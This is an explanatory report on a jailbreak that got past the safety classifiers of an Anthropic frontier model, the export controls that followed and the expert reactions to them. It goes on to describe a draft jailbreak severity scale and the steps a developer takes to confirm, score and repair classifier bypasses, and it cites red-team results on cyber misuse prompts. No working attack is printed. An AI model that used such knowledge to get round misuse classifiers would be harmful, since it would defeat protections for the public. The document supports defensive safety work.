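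The government publicly cited "national security concerns." According to Dong, Anthropic believed officials considered the existence of a jailbreak sufficient grounds to act. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead emphasized the company's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. This complaint is about how Anthropic responded, and it could be justified even if the bypass itself was minor.

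Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases of leading models. The second point is hard to dispute, given UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic's best evidence came from giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

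The comparison is persuasive about what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. It is weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique, because a demonstration shows only the least a technique can do. To find out what else it could do, testers would have to use it on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic's account does not describe such a test.

Many security professionals sided with the company. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories to an open letter of 14 June, including Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos. The letter asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing risks. More than 100 people had signed by the time *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to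 ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) was published.

The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and also that the order took the best capabilities away from defenders. These arguments are in tension. If other models are about as good, defenders lose little by switching, but if Fable 5 is much better, a bypass of its safeguards is more serious. Both arguments can be true only if Fable 5 was better overall and the bypass exposed no capabilities that rival models lacked, so the letter's case depends on the same comparison with rival models as Anthropic's.

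William Wright, who runs the firm Closed Door Security, did not sign. He thought that the government's reaction suggested real worries about jailbreaks, but that cutting off access so abruptly created chaos for the company and for critical industries.

CAISI later praised both the old and the new safeguards, even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's verdict fairly, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. The verdict does not settle whether the order was justified, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

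### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
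|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Experts work much faster, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

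The sum of the scores determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores is similar to multiplying risks. For example, if each point tripled the seriousness, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on each of two axes would be nine times as serious.

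With a sum alone, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score high by being broad, easy and public. Under the draft, scoring therefore stops if the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. In all other cases, the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak combines dangerously with another.

The draft illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have been fairly low, depending on how hard the technique was to find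 and use. The assessors could then have raised the level, because the draft lists a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same result, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and works every time. The model did the same thing in both years, so the score differs only because the available alternatives have changed.

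By the same reasoning, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison holds and the technique could do no more than the researchers showed. Anthropic benefits from a scale that gives this result. But outsiders can check the central judgement by giving the same tasks to other models, whereas they could not check a bare assurance that the jailbreak was minor.

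Measuring a jailbreak only against current tools can hide how much attackers have gained. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and somebody jailbreaks all five. Each jailbreak scores zero because the other four models can do the same, yet attackers can do far more than they could the month before. Also scoring each jailbreak against the tools available a year earlier would reveal this gain.

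The choice of comparison also matters because attackers do not always need a jailbreak. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on several models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation in 44 per cent of cases, compared with under 16 per cent for every closed frontier model and under 1 per cent for the best two. A violation may not be useful to an expert, so an assessor who wants to give a low score for capability gain should check that the open-weight model's answer is as good as the one obtained through the bypass.

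Levels can also go out of date. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score if someone posts it online the next day. Anthropic's September policy change also moved the boundary, permitting some of the work that the classifiers blocked in June.

### From a report to a repair

The developer first has to confirm a reported bypass. Testers repeat the technique many times on the current version of the live service, from an ordinary account, and note how often it works. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer. A dangerous request that produced a vague answer is less urgent than one that produced working code. The testers also need to find out whether the classifier failed to flag the answer or the software delivered it despite a flag, since retraining the classifier will not fix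 the software.

After learning of a technique that bypasses the classifier, the developer can search stored conversations for earlier uses of it. If there are none, the developer may have time for a careful repair. If one account has used the technique hundreds of times, the developer should close that account first.

The developer should next compare the jailbroken model with other tools, giving the other models the same hints and the same number of tries. If the jailbroken model finds 9 of 10 flaws, the gain is small if the best public alternative finds 8 and large if it finds 1. The test set should include harder tasks than the reporter tried. No scanner provides a baseline for weapons, but the developer can measure how much the jailbreak helps people with weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes preliminary results from a trial of this kind with a recently discovered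 jailbreak.

A good repair may take weeks, so the developer may need a temporary measure. The developer can lower the threshold for the affected subject or send all requests on that subject to a weaker model, which is much less drastic than a suspension. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

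For a lasting fix, the developer retrains the classifier on the attack. A 99 per cent block rate on the original wording is encouraging, but an attacker will change the wording, so the developer should also test the classifier on variations kept out of the training data.

The developer then needs to test the new classifier for false alarms before it replaces the old one, for example by running both in the background on a million ordinary coding exchanges. Suppose the old version flags 500 and the new one flags 800, with 480 in common. If people read 100 of the 320 newly flagged exchanges and find 97 harmless, the new version will interrupt about 310 harmless exchanges per million that the old one did not. The developer can decide whether the bypass was serious enough to justify those interruptions, or whether a few more harmless training examples would reduce them. It should also rerun the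 stored attacks, in case the new version no longer catches some of them.

Disclosure usually has to happen in stages. The person who reported the bypass and any government partners can have the details early, but publishing the technique before the repair would only make the bypass easier to find. In June, Anthropic committed to notifying the government of significant jailbreaks and to sharing the new safeguards so that others can test them. Its public account of the Fable 5 repair gave the block rate but no figure for the added false alarms, so customers knew that false alarms had increased but not by how much. Publishing both numbers would have helped attackers very little.

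If a safety case bases its estimate of risk on how much effort a bypass takes, as *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) does, the developer also has to update it when that effort changes. If testers needed 40 hours to find a bypass before launch and need 10 hours to find the next one, more people will be able to find one, and the developer has to raise its estimate even though it has repaired every bypass found so far.
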